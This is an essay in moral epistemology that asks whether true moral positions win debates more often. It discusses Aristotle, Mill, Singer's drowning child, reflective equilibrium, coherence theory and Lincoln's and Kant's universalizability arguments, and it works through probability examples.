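# Whether true moral positions have a built-in advantage in argument

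## What it would mean for moral truth to have an advantage

Some philosophers hold that a true moral position is easier to defend in argument than a false one, whoever defends it. If they are right, a fair debate can help people find out what they ought to do, as well as who speaks better. The idea is at least as old as Aristotle, who stated it near the start of a treatise on public speaking in the fourth century BC.

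### Aristotle and Mill

Aristotle argues in the *Rhetoric* that rhetoric is useful because true things and just things "have a natural tendency to prevail over their opposites". He grants that a trained speaker can argue either side of a question, but he denies that the facts support both sides equally well, and says that true and better things are "practically always easier to prove and easier to believe in". This view depends on his belief that people have enough natural instinct for the truth that they usually reach it.

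Aristotle knew that the wrong side sometimes wins, and he had several explanations. One is that speakers argue incompetently. In W. Rhys Roberts's translation, speakers are to blame when judges decide badly. In George Kennedy's translation, *On Rhetoric*, the true and the just lose to their opposites instead. Editors have disagreed since at least 1877 about how to print the Greek word at issue. Other explanations concern the audience. Some are people "whom one cannot instruct", however exact the speaker's knowledge. Jurors let friendship, hatred or self-interest cloud their view, and because a lawsuit concerns somebody else's affairs, they tend to surrender to whichever litigant pleases them. Delivery also matters, which Aristotle attributes to "the defects of our hearers".

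These explanations are plausible, but they make the claim hard to test. Someone who can blame every loss by the true side on a clumsy speaker or a biased jury can keep believing that truth tends to win, whatever happens. A proper test requires defining equal skill and a fair hearing beforehand.

John Thorp points out in *Aristotle's Rhetorodicy* (2012) that if Aristotle meant the claim seriously, people who do not know the answer to a question could discover it by holding a debate. Thorp found only four commentators who had noticed this, so he reconstructs the grounds for the claim himself. One is that when two sides criticise each other, everyone learns more about the matter. Another is that ethics and practical deliberation do not allow mathematical precision, so people have to go by what seems true, and Aristotle thought that the same faculty grasps both the truth and what resembles it.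 Thorp also suspects that the reasoning slides from "debate will discover the likely truth" to "debate will likely discover the truth". These are very different claims, because a debate might reliably show which view looks better given what the audience already believes, even if much of what the audience believes is wrong.

A second gap separates proving from persuading. Aristotle says that people are most convinced when they think something has been demonstrated. Christof Rapp reads this as a claim about what persuades an audience. Jamie Dow, in *Pistis and Apodeixis* (2024), takes it to mean that a demonstration gives a belief its most secure basis, whether or not it persuades the most people. Dow's evidence is that Aristotle elsewhere says persuasion depends heavily on the speaker's character, the hearers' emotions and the delivery. On Dow's reading, Aristotle could consistently think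 that the truth has better proofs and that the side with better proofs often loses the argument. The phrase "easier to believe in" suggests he also expected better proofs to help persuade audiences to some extent.

John Stuart Mill was much more doubtful that truth prevails. In *On Liberty* (1859), he called the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution one of those "pleasant falsehoods" that people repeat until they become commonplaces. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. He thought people are no more zealous for truth than they often are for error, and that enough legal or social punishment will usually stop the spread of either. For Mill, truth's advantage is that even if persecutors extinguish a true opinion several times, people will generally rediscover it over the ages, until it reappears at a moment when it can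 survive. He does not explain here why false opinions should not come back in the same way, and a convenient falsehood surely can. He must also assume that something keeps leading people to the true opinion in particular.

None of this contradicts Aristotle, since imprisoning people for their views is not arguing with them. Where people can speak freely, Mill is fairly optimistic and expects wrong opinions and practices to "gradually yield to fact and argument". He says that in geometry all the argument is on one side, but that in morals, religion and politics, three-fourths of the arguments for any disputed opinion consist in "dispelling the appearances" that favour a different one. So if true moral positions have an advantage, we should expect to see most of it in how easily their defenders can answer objections and explain why the rival view looked attractive.

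### The claim stated precisely

Suppose two equally skilled speakers debate a moral question, one defending a true position and the other a false one, and a *judge* (a person, an audience or an AI model) decides which side argued better. The *truth advantage* is the true positions' win rate minus the false positions' win rate over many such debates. If true positions win 60% of the time and false ones 40%, the truth advantage is 20 percentage points. It could also be zero or negative.

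The claim at issue is that the truth advantage is positive and comes from a *structural advantage*, meaning one that lies in the content of a position and its links to other claims. *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*, a 2017 essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, is a popular modern statement of this claim. Alexander calls violence, documentaries and emotional rhetoric symmetric weapons because they work equally well for people who are right and people who are wrong, so those who rely on them should expect to win about half the time. He calls logical debate an asymmetric weapon because logic, when done properly, "can only prove things that are true". This is too strong, since a valid argument from a false premise can have a false conclusion, and in ethics people often disagree about the premises. Alexander restricts his claim to ideal conditions, in which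 the participants are charitable, intelligent and wise, and admits that such conditions may never occur.

Three other things can make a position win, and it is easy to mistake any of them for a structural advantage.

The most obvious other reason a side might win is the speaker's skill, since a gifted advocate can win with a weak case. An experimenter can largely remove this factor by having the speakers swap sides, as researchers do with AI debaters. The remaining advantage is a *position effect*, which is a measured tendency, from any cause, for one side of a question to win regardless of who defends it.

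A position effect may reflect only the audience's prior sympathy. The same speech against imprisoning debtors will go down better with debtors than with creditors, however skilled the speaker. For Aristotle, even a complete rhetorician can fail to persuade, just as a good doctor can lose patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Rhetoric* (2002) lists bias, partisanship, stubbornness and corruption among the things in an audience that rhetoric cannot alter.

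The remaining factor is how easy a view is to state. Alexander discusses this in a later, gloomier Slate Star Codex essay, *Asymmetric Weapons Gone Bad*. He thinks the United States should raise the pay of members of Congress and other top officials to around $1 million a year. By his estimate, this would cost about $2 per person and would pay for itself many times over if it attracted slightly better candidates. But he thinks he would lose the argument on television, where an opponent would need only one sentence about starving single mothers. Whether or not he is right about salaries, the side whose view is quicker to explain has an advantage in a short exchange that is unrelated to whether the view is true.

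More argument can at first take an honest student further from the truth, if the easy arguments on a question favour one side and the hard ones favour the other. Alexander's opinion of the minimum wage was favourable at fifteen, unfavourable at twenty, favourable again at twenty-five and confused at thirty. So a position probably has no single truth advantage. It might lose a five-minute exchange but win a month of correspondence. Simplicity is also, in a sense, part of a position's content, so the two are not entirely separate. A reasonable test is whether the advantage persists once both sides have had time to say everything they want to say.

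### What a win is worth as evidence

If true positions do win more often, then a win is some evidence of truth. How much depends on the size of the advantage.

In the 60/40 case, suppose an observer begins with no idea which side is right, so her credence (her degree of belief) in the position is 50%. The position then wins one debate. A true position had a 60% chance of winning and a false one 40%, so the win is 1.5 times as likely if the position is true. Her odds move from 1:1 to 1.5:1, so a whole debate has raised her credence only from 50% to 60%.

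Repeated wins are stronger evidence, though. If the position wins five independent contests in a row, she multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time and ends at about 7.6:1, or a credence of roughly 88%. A true position would win all five about 8% of the time, and a false one about 1% of the time. Losses count equally in the other direction, so three wins and two losses leave her at 60%, the same as a single win. Someone who began at 10% instead of 50% would be at only about 46% after five straight wins.

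| Share of even contests that true positions win | Credence after 1 win | After 5 independent wins | After 10 independent wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Even a modest truth advantage would therefore be very useful to anyone who could collect enough independent results, but it is hard to ensure that the results are independent.

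If the same judge hears all five debates and her existing sympathies decide every one, the last four wins add no information to the first, and the observer should stay at 60%. Even a small chance of this weakens the evidence considerably. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the judge's leaning decides the whole series, that such leanings favour the truth 60% of the time, and that the five results are otherwise independent. Five straight wins then justify a credence of about 73%, down from 88%. If the chance is one in two, the figure is about 62%. A fixed leaning makes long winning streaks more likely, so the observer should suspect one more strongly as the streak grows.

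Changing judges helps only if the new ones have different leanings. Alexander compares people trying to perceive the truth to instruments in a hurricane. If a thousand trustworthy observers in different parts of the storm average their readings, the stray gusts cancel out. But judges who share an upbringing share biases, and averaging their verdicts doesn't remove those. Mill observed that the same causes that make a man a Churchman in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. If a hundred London Churchmen award a religious debate to the Church, their verdicts therefore count as far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The same is true of a hundred debates in which the speakers repeat one argument with an unnoticed mistake.

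The 60% figure is an assumption. Measuring it would require debates on questions whose true answers are already known. Arithmetic has plenty of these, but in ethics the best candidates are questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and those are also where judges have the strongest prior sympathies. A high win rate for the accepted answer could therefore come from its truth or from the judges' sympathies.

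### What "true" means for a moral position

The word "true" still needs explaining. According to Kennedy's notes, Aristotle believed that truth is grounded in nature and that reason can grasp it, whereas the sophists, who taught argument professionally, thought judgments came from convention. Modern philosophers can choose among more accounts of moral truth, and the claim that it has an advantage in argument means something different under each.

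A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. For a realist, a truth advantage would be a substantive discovery, because such truths could exist without arguments leading people towards them. The realist therefore needs to explain why argument would favour true claims. One possible explanation is that people can recognise certain moral truths directly and argument extends that recognition to harder cases. If people's starting convictions have no connection with the facts, argument will only make their errors more consistent with one another.

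Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning or agreement would produce. On T. M. Scanlon's version, roughly, an act is wrong if people looking for common rules could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Some constructivists define the procedure as argument under ideal conditions, so on their view true positions win ideal arguments by definition. But real debates have time limits and tired judges, and often take place without the people most affected. How closely their results match those of the ideal procedure is an empirical question.

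Expressivists think that moral statements express attitudes, such as disapproval or a commitment to live a certain way, rather than describe facts. Many of them still use the word "true", but in a thin sense, in which calling it true that cruelty is wrong is just agreeing that cruelty is wrong. An expressivist who believes in a truth advantage therefore believes, roughly, that the attitudes she endorses tend to win fair arguments. She can check this against how such arguments turn out, but someone with opposed attitudes would count the opposite results as evidence of a truth advantage.

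An error theorist agrees with the realist that moral statements try to describe facts, but thinks there are no such facts, so every claim that something is right or wrong is false. In a debate between "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is a duty", neither side is true, so there is no truth advantage to measure. (The bare denial that eating meat is wrong is true on this view, but so is the bare denial that torture is wrong.) An error theorist can accept any measured position effect, but will explain it by psychology or by how well the winning view fits the judge's other beliefs.

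### Four possible sources

A judge can look for each proposed source of a structural advantage in an argument without first settling what moral truth is. A defender of a true position should be able to treat like cases alike, so that an opponent cannot produce a parallel case in which the position gives an embarrassing answer. Universalizability is the requirement that a moral judgment hold for every case with the same relevant features, whoever occupies the roles. It should count against positions that people hold only because of the role they happen to occupy. A false position may need more ad hoc premises, which have no independent support and serve only to escape counterexamples. A person who holds a true position should also be able to survive cross-examination without contradicting her other sincere beliefs, an idea that goes back to Socrates' claim in Plato's *Gorgias* that nobody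 ever refutes the truth.

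## Consistency across cases

In a consistency argument, a speaker tries to show that two cases are alike in every morally relevant respect, so that anyone who judges them differently is mistaken. The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known example in 1972. A man passes a pond where a child is drowning. Only he can save the child, and doing so will ruin his suit. Almost everyone thinks he must wade in. Yet many of them think they may spend their spare money on luxuries when it could feed a starving child abroad. In both cases somebody badly needs help and the helper would lose something fairly minor, so Singer concluded that people in rich countries ought to give away much more than they do.

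### The steps of the argument

The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar have developed a model of how people handle such pairs of cases, which they call moral consistency reasoning. It relies on a common division in psychology between fast, emotional intuition and slow, deliberate thinking. Paulo (2019), in *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, applies the model to Singer's example in five steps:

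1. The listener reacts quickly to each case. She feels that the man must save the child in the pond, and feels no such duty towards the child abroad.
2. Thinking more slowly, she notices that the cases look similar although her reactions differ, and she looks for a difference that would justify this. Distance is an obvious candidate.
3. She checks the candidate against her intuitions. If distance in itself doesn't seem to matter, the inconsistency starts to bother her and she wants to get rid of it.
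4. She either revises whichever judgment she finds less tenable, which ends the process, or thinks of another difference.
5. If she has thought of another difference, someone can describe a new pair of cases without it, and the process starts again.

Singer went through this process himself. A critic might object that the man at the pond is the only person who can help, whereas millions of people could feed the starving child. Singer answered by imagining other people around the pond who do nothing. He argued that the man must still save the child, because other people's failure to do their duty does not remove his own.

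"The man must save the child" does not logically contradict "I need not feed the child abroad", since the two judgments concern different cases. Campbell and Kumar call such responses practically inconsistent, meaning that they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same. To get a logical contradiction, the speaker has to add that the cases do not differ in any relevant way and that like cases deserve like verdicts. Few people would reject the principle about like cases, so the listener is left with three claims that cannot all be true: the man must save the child, she may buy luxuries instead of feeding the child abroad, and the cases are relevantly alike.

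Suppose she is 95% sure about the pond, 90% sure that the luxuries are fine and 70% sure that the cases are alike. At most two of the three claims can be true, so her credences should add up to no more than 200%. They add up to 255%, so she has to give up 55 points somewhere. If she keeps her confidence about the pond and about how alike the cases are, she can be at most 35% sure that the luxuries are fine. If she keeps her confidence about the pond and the luxuries, she can be at most 15% sure that the cases are alike. The inconsistency doesn't determine which she should do, so in practice the argument moves people towards whatever they were surest of beforehand.

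### Three ways out

She can name a relevant difference, such as that a drowning child is a rare emergency, whereas famine relief could take her spare money every month for the rest of her life. Singer's defender could reply by describing a man who passes a drowning child every morning. Much of the argument is about such differences, and naming one is often a good answer, because most pairs of real cases differ in some way that matters.

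She can also revise the judgment that the argument started from. Hardly anyone does this with the pond, which is why it suits Singer's purposes so well, but in other cases the choice is less clear. Campbell and Kumar give the example of Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who was fleeing the Nazis when he collapsed, snow-blind and close to death, at a Norwegian family's door. The mother thought they would have to hand him over, because the Nazis would murder the whole family if they found him. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were in Jan's position. She could not bear the thought of that family surrendering Marius, so her own family protected Jan. But she would have been just as consistent if she had decided that the Oslo family should surrender Marius. Paulo adds that the comparison troubled her partly because she saw Jan, a fellow Norwegian,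 as one of her own people. A family that saw him as an outsider might have felt no inconsistency.

Finally, she can accept the unwelcome result, as the philosopher James Rachels did with the view that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. In *Killing and Starving to Death* (1979), he calls this a radical idea and says that, if it is true, some of our intuitions are mistaken and we must reject them. A speaker who accepts the unwelcome result is no longer inconsistent, but she may still lose the audience.

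Extreme positions therefore have an advantage in this kind of argument whether or not they are true. Someone who thinks that nobody ever has a duty to help strangers has consistent views about the pond and the famine. So does someone who thinks we must keep giving until we are nearly as poor as the people we help. Most people hold a view somewhere in between, so they must explain why some needs create duties and others do not. This makes their view the hardest of the three to defend against a series of cases chosen to challenge it, even if it is correct.

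Singer's own argument also relies on more than consistency. As Elizabeth Harman describes it in *Is It Reasonable to Rely on Intuition in Ethics* (2015), Singer uses the pond to support the general principle that we should prevent bad things from happening whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, and then applies that principle to famine. But many principles fit the verdict about the pond. A listener could just as consistently accept a weaker one, such as a duty to perform easy rescues when she is at the scene.

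### Arguing from matched cases

To show that a difference is irrelevant, philosophers often construct two cases that are identical in every other way. In Rachels's famous pair, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath for an inheritance. Jones goes to the bathroom planning to do the same, finds that his cousin has slipped and hit his head, and watches him drown. Smith seems no worse than Jones, and Rachels concluded that killing in itself is no worse than letting die. If typical killings are worse, it must be because of other factors, such as motive.

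Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objected to this kind of inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he objected that Rachels assumes that if a factor matters morally at all, it must make a difference in every pair of cases where only that factor varies. That would follow if each factor added a fixed amount to the moral status of an act, but factors might combine in other ways. Suppose that killing an innocent person is twice as bad as letting one die, but that killing a murderous attacker and letting him die are both entirely permissible. Twice zero is zero, so a matched pair of self-defence cases would show no difference between killing and letting die, and anyone who generalised from that pair would be wrong.

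This objection also applies to Singer's drowning child argument. A consistency argument compares cases that are alike in every relevant respect, so in principle it needs no assumption about how factors combine. In practice, the speaker shows that the cases are alike by removing the differences one at a time. Singer's defender first asks whether distance alone matters, then whether the presence of other potential helpers does. Even if neither matters alone, they might matter together. A cautious defender should therefore change both at once and check whether the verdict about the pond stays the same.

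Kagan's point can protect true positions from a misleading pair of cases, but defenders of false ones can use it too. A speaker caught in any inconsistency can say that the factors must interact somehow. This is a serious answer only if she can explain why they would interact that way and, ideally, predict the verdict in a new case.

### Why truth might help, and a toy model

If moral verdicts on like cases are either true or false, all the true verdicts agree with one another, and a false verdict on one case conflicts with every true verdict on the others. So a person who defends a true position has an advantage as long as her audience already judges most like cases correctly. Paulo argues for consistency on the more modest ground that when two moral intuitions contradict each other, at least one of them is false.

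The numbers in this illustrative model are invented. A person judges three cases that are alike in every relevant respect, so the same verdict is correct for all three. She judges each correctly with probability 0.8, and her mistakes are independent. A debater then defends a verdict on a fourth such case, and his opponent looks through her three judgments for one that contradicts it.

If the debater's verdict is false, any correct judgment contradicts it. It avoids contradiction only if she got all three cases wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, so his opponent finds a contradiction 99.2% of the time. If his verdict is true, it avoids contradiction only if she got all three right, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so his opponent finds a contradiction 48.8% of the time.

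| How accurate her judgments are | How often they contradict a false verdict | How often they contradict a true verdict | Advantage for truth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, independent | 99.9% | 27.1% | 72.8 |
| 0.8, independent | 99.2% | 48.8% | 50.4 |
| 0.6, independent | 93.6% | 78.4% | 15.2 |
| 0.5, independent | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0 |
| 0.4, independent | 78.4% | 93.6% | −15.2 |
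| 0.8, all right or all wrong together | 80% | 20% | 60 |

Even when a fairly reliable judge considers three like cases, at least one of her judgments contradicts a true position almost half the time. A single counterexample is therefore weak evidence against a position, since one is only about twice as likely to turn up if the position is false. The absence of any counterexample is much stronger evidence for a position, because true positions escape contradiction 64 times as often as false ones. Counting the judgments on each side also helps, since most of the three contradict a false position 89.6% of the time and a true one only 10.4% of the time. A debate in which both sides can bring up every like case they know should therefore favour the truth more than one in which the first good counterexample wins.

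The advantage disappears when the judgments are only as accurate as chance (0.5), and it reverses when they are less accurate. For example, an audience raised to believe that some group of people hardly matters will have many firm judgments about how to treat that group, most of them wrong in the same direction. A speaker who defends the true view about one more case will then seem inconsistent.

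Suppose instead that her three judgments are always right or wrong together, perhaps because she inferred them all from one principle. They now contradict a false verdict 80% of the time and a true one 20% of the time. The gap is slightly larger than before, but she is worse off because extra cases no longer help. With eleven independent judgments, the majority would be right about 99% of the time, whereas eleven linked judgments are right 80% of the time, the same as one. A single person's verdicts on similar cases are shaped by the same upbringing and emotional reactions, so I expect real judgments to be closer to linked than to independent.

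The model also assumes that everyone agrees which cases are alike, but that is usually what the speakers dispute. Many moral disputes involve no like cases. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied Paris who had to choose between caring for his mother and joining the Free French. Paulo points out that the student's two inclinations are not inconsistent in Campbell and Kumar's sense, because both are appropriate responses to different demands. An opponent therefore has no inconsistency to expose, so consistency gives neither choice an advantage.

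### Reflective equilibrium and its critics

Moral philosophers mostly pursue consistency through a method that John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The thinker begins with her considered judgments, the ones she makes when she is calm and well informed and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, she changes one or the other, and she continues until they fit. In the narrow version she makes only minor corrections to her initial judgments. In the wide version she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics, and she may abandon much of what she first believed. The aim is coherence, which requires beliefs to be consistent and to support one another.

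Richard Brandt complained in 1979 that making moral beliefs fit together only reshuffles prejudices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that he thought nobody had given a reason to believe that a person's initial confidence in a moral belief matches its credibility. If her initial beliefs are fictions, they will still be fictions after she makes them coherent.

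T. M. Scanlon replies that the justification comes from the process, in which people learn more about their judgments and often change them. This is a good defense of the wide version, since someone who has considered the main rival theories and objections usually has a more credible view than someone who has considered none. Another reply is that there is no alternative. Carl Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgment of some kind. That may be right, but the best available method could still be a poor one. Reflection can remove a prejudice only if the thinker has some other belief that conflicts with it, and whether she has one depends on the beliefs she started with.

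Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath made this point in 2010 by imagining someone whose considered judgment is that killing at random is morally required. He might be calm, well informed, disinterested and confident, so his judgment would pass the usual tests. Defenders of reflective equilibrium could admit only reasonable judgments, but then the method would depend mainly on whatever makes a judgment reasonable, which it does not explain.

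Most defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to filter judgments in advance, because they think the thinker should decide what is reasonable while considering all the relevant theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a comparison with a scientist unshakeably committed to creationism, whose conclusions may be unreasonable although he seems to follow scientific procedure. Few people would blame the procedure. Scanlon likewise says that we can accept that a person has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without accepting that her principles are justified. These replies save the method by giving up the claim that equilibrium is a reliable sign of truth. Tristram McPherson's *The Methodological Irrelevance of Reflective Equilibrium* (2015) goes further and argues that the method describes our moral sensibilities, but does not explain how moral knowledge is possible or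 show whether we have any.

Rawls also accepted that different people might reach different equilibria, and that one person might reach different ones depending on how her reflection went. If two people reach equilibrium with incompatible positions, at least one of them holds a false position but could still answer every consistency argument against it. Consistency would then give neither person an advantage in a debate between them.

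### Coherent but immoral people

A fully coherent position could still be very bad. Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose other values all fit this aim. This Caligula overlooks no facts and does not make an exception for himself out of confusion, and he has no commitment that an opponent could use against him.

Gibbard was responding to Christine Korsgaard, who argues that anyone who values anything is committed to valuing humanity, in himself and in others. If that is right, Caligula is incoherent after all, because he values his own projects and must therefore value other people's capacity to have theirs. The difficult step is from valuing his own humanity to valuing everyone's. Caligula can say that he values his projects because they are his, or because they hurt people, and it is hard to find a contradiction in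 either answer.

Sharon Street calls such characters "ideally coherent eccentrics" and discusses several of them in a 2009 article. Another is Derek Parfit's man who cares about his future pleasures and pains normally, except that he is indifferent to what happens on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this plainly irrational. Street, a constructivist, disagrees because she thinks a person's reasons depend on that person's own values. She argues that we find these characters irrational because we picture them as ordinary people with one odd preference. A fully coherent eccentric would be much stranger than that, and she thinks that once we imagine him in detail, it becomes more plausible that he has the reasons he thinks he has.

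A realist can reject this conclusion and say that Caligula is coherent but wrong. Caligula would then be a counterexample to any claim that coherence guarantees moral truth. On Street's view, Caligula makes no mistake about his own reasons, so there is no truth for argument to lead him to.

An ideally coherent Caligula matters less to the claim about debates, because a debater has to convince the judge, not her opponent. Most judges have many beliefs that conflict with the view that suffering is good, so a speaker defending that view would struggle to persuade them however coherent he was. Real people who defend cruelty are also seldom ideally coherent. They usually love somebody, resent being hurt and think some injuries are unfair, and an opponent can argue from any of these attitudes. The more worrying case is a judge who shares a coherent but false outlook with everyone around her.

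### What the formal results require

Several philosophers have used probability theory to study whether coherent beliefs are more likely to be true. In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield gave a short argument that they are not. In their example, a detective has strong evidence, including eyewitnesses, that a man called Dunnit committed a murder, but a credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. She then learns that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding this belief makes her beliefs much more coherent, but it cannot make them more likely to all be true, because each added belief could be false. If her earlier beliefs had a 30% chance of all being true, and the twin has a 90% chance of existing given those beliefs, the chance that all her beliefs are true falls to 27%. In the same way, a person who adds a general principle to explain her verdicts on twenty cases makes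 her moral views more coherent but less likely to all be true.

This is correct but does not settle much. Discovering the twin lowers the probability that *all* the detective's beliefs are true, but it raises the probability that Dunnit is guilty, which is what she wants to know. Consistency arguments depend more on whether agreement between separate judgments makes those judgments more likely to be right.

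*Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, and *Against Coherence* (2005), by Erik Olsson, study this question by treating beliefs like reports from witnesses. Agreement between witnesses is good evidence when the witnesses are independent and each is partially reliable. Witnesses are independent if, once we know what happened, one witness's report gives no further information about what another will report. A witness is partially reliable if they are more likely to report something when it is true than when it is false. If three independent witnesses each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, their agreement favours their answer by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. If two of them copied the third, the ratio is only 4 to 1. If all three answer at random, their agreement is not evidence for their answer.

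An observer who does not know whether the witnesses are reliable can still learn something from their agreement, because unreliable witnesses would usually disagree. How much she learns depends on how many answers were possible. Suppose there is a 50% chance that three witnesses always tell the truth and a 50% chance that each answers at random. If they all pick the same man out of ten equally likely suspects, there is about a 99% chance that he is guilty. If they all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, there is a 90% chance that their answer is correct. Moral debates are often about whether some act is wrong, which is a yes-or-no question, so people are more likely to agree by chance.

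Both books also show that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even when the witnesses are independent and partially reliable and other things are equal. Bovens and Hartmann explain that one set of reports can be more probable than another if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, but less probable if they are more reliable, so no ranking by coherence alone could be right in both situations. Agreement still has some value, but a judge cannot reliably compare two moral outlooks by asking which is more coherent.

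Independence is especially hard to achieve in ethics. If a woman revises her verdict on famine to match her verdict on the pond, the agreement between them is no further evidence for either, because she produced it. Norman Daniels saw a related danger in reflective equilibrium, so he required the background theories that support a moral principle to draw partly on judgments other than those the principle was designed to fit. Otherwise the theories would add no new support. Partial reliability is a separate assumption, and coherence cannot establish it without some initial trust in the judgments.

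### What people do when they notice an inconsistency

If people never changed their minds when shown an inconsistency, true positions would have no advantage in practice. *Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,313 people used a six-point scale to rate five pairs of cases that the researchers considered morally equivalent, and later rated them again. In the first round, participants rated the two cases differently in 62% of pairs. Most of these gaps must have been small, because the average gap was only about one point.

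On reconsidering, people removed 46% of the inconsistencies completely and reduced another 17%, while 30% stayed the same and 7% got worse. People improved more when they saw both cases on one screen, which is roughly how an opponent presents them in a debate. Their average inconsistency score fell by 38%, compared with 23% among people who saw the cases one at a time again. A third group also saw their earlier answers and had to say whether those answers were consistent. Their average score fell by 48%, but the difference from the 38% group was not statistically significant. Some people recognised that they had been inconsistent but still did not change their answers.

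So there is some pressure towards consistency, although it is far from irresistible. These figures measure only the gap between two ratings, so they cannot show whether people corrected the worse judgment or made the better one worse.

Horne, Powell and Hummel (2015), in *A Single Counterexample Leads to Moral Belief Revision*, tested what happens when a case conflicts with a general principle. The principle, which earlier research had found most people strongly endorse, was that when lives are at stake, people should always use "whatever means necessary to save the most lives". The case was the Transplant dilemma, in which a surgeon could kill one person and use the organs to save five. Almost everyone thinks the killing would be wrong.

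In the first experiment, 195 people recruited online judged six short stories. The last story was the Transplant dilemma for one group and a story with no moral content for the control group. Everyone then rated the principle on a slider from 0 to 100, among other statements that disguised the purpose of the study. About six hours later, 67 of them returned and rated it again. Among these 67, the Transplant group agreed with the principle less than the control group did, by 0.79 standard deviations at first and 0.59 after the delay. The second experiment, with a final sample of 117, gave similar results. A randomly chosen person from the control group had about an 80% chance (50% would mean no effect) of rating the principle higher than a randomly chosen person from the Transplant group, both immediately and after the delay. Among participants who rated the principle only after the delay,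 the figure was 67%.

These are large effects for one short story, and they lasted longer than a passing emotional reaction probably would. The evidence is weaker because about two-thirds of the participants in each experiment did not come back, although their first ratings did not differ reliably from those of the people who did. The researchers also did not measure anyone's agreement before the dilemma, so they inferred the change from the difference between groups.

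It is also unclear how much of the change came from people changing their minds. The researchers acknowledge that some participants may not have had killing in mind when they read "whatever means necessary". The dilemma may have shown these people what the principle meant, and they may never have believed it in that sense. Lerner and Leslie (2013) note that people often endorse false universal statements, such as "All ducks lay eggs", which is untrue of male ducks. Someone can agree with a sentence containing "always" while thinking only of typical cases. A good counterexample would then lead them to state their view more precisely, which is useful in a debate whichever side is right.

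Horne and colleagues call belief revision a necessary first step toward moral progress, but they do not show that their participants went any further. Almost all the participants were sure about the surgeon, so they lowered their confidence in the principle. A committed utilitarian, who thinks that the right act is the one with the best consequences, might instead keep the principle and conclude that the surgeon should operate. The experiment moved people towards the truth only if the principle is false, and their ratings would be the same if the principle were true.

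## Universalizability and reversing roles

Abraham Lincoln tried to show that nobody could defend slavery without also defending his own enslavement. In *Notes Regarding Slavery*, which his biographers tentatively dated to July 1854, he supposes that A can prove he has a right to enslave B, and asks why B may not "snatch the same argument" and prove that he may enslave A. If A justifies slavery by colour, he must be a slave to the first man he meets with fairer skin, and if he justifies it by intellect, to the first man he meets who is cleverer. If he says that he may enslave B because it is in his interest, then anyone who can make it his own interest to enslave A has the right to do so.

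### The form of Lincoln's argument

The argument relies on universalizability, so whatever A says about himself and B must hold for anyone else who stands in the same relation. For colour, it goes like this:

1. A says that he may enslave B because his skin is lighter than B's.
2. If that is a good reason, it is a good reason for everyone, so anyone may enslave a person with darker skin.
3. Somebody has lighter skin than A.
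4. So that person may enslave A.

A will not accept the conclusion, and he can't dispute the fact about other people's skin, so he has to give up the general rule and, with it, his reason for enslaving B. He can still look for another reason, which is why Lincoln has to move on to intellect and then to interest. Someone who thinks that no one may enslave anyone already judges A and B the same way, so an opponent gains nothing by swapping them.

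A slaveholder could still answer that Lincoln had misstated his rule by turning the difference between A, who is white, and B, who is black, into a scale from lighter to darker. Many slaveholders believed in a sharp line between races, under which no white man could be a slave however dark his skin. That rule is as universal as the one Lincoln attacked, and a white man can accept everything that follows from it. To challenge it, Lincoln would have to ask A what he thinks of the rule as applied to a case in which A is black, or ask why ancestry should matter at all. The first question goes beyond the four steps above.

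The argument about interest has a different gap, because a ruthless man might agree that others may enslave him if they can. He would mean only that they would do no wrong by trying, and he would rely on his gun to stop them. He can't give this answer if he also claims that his slaves have a duty to obey him, since he would then have a duty to obey anyone who could profit from owning him. If two people could each profit from owning the other, each would have a duty to obey the other.

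### Kant's test

In 1785 Immanuel Kant made a version of this requirement the basis of morality. His test applies to maxims, the principles on which people act. A person may act only on a maxim that she could at the same time will everyone to follow, as though it were a law of nature. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, stresses that the test doesn't depend on the person's tastes, because Kant is asking what she can will without contradiction. Kant thought a maxim could fail in two ways.

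Some maxims produce a contradiction in conception, meaning that nobody can coherently imagine everyone following them. In Kant's example, a man borrows money on a promise to repay it that he knows he cannot keep. If everyone in need did this, lenders would not believe such promises and he could not get his loan. Other maxims produce a contradiction in the will. We can imagine a world in which nobody ever helps anyone in need, but anyone with goals will sometimes need help to achieve them, so she cannot will such a world without willing the frustration of her own goals. Kant linked the first kind of failure to strict duties and the second to wider ones, which leave people some choice about how to fulfil them.

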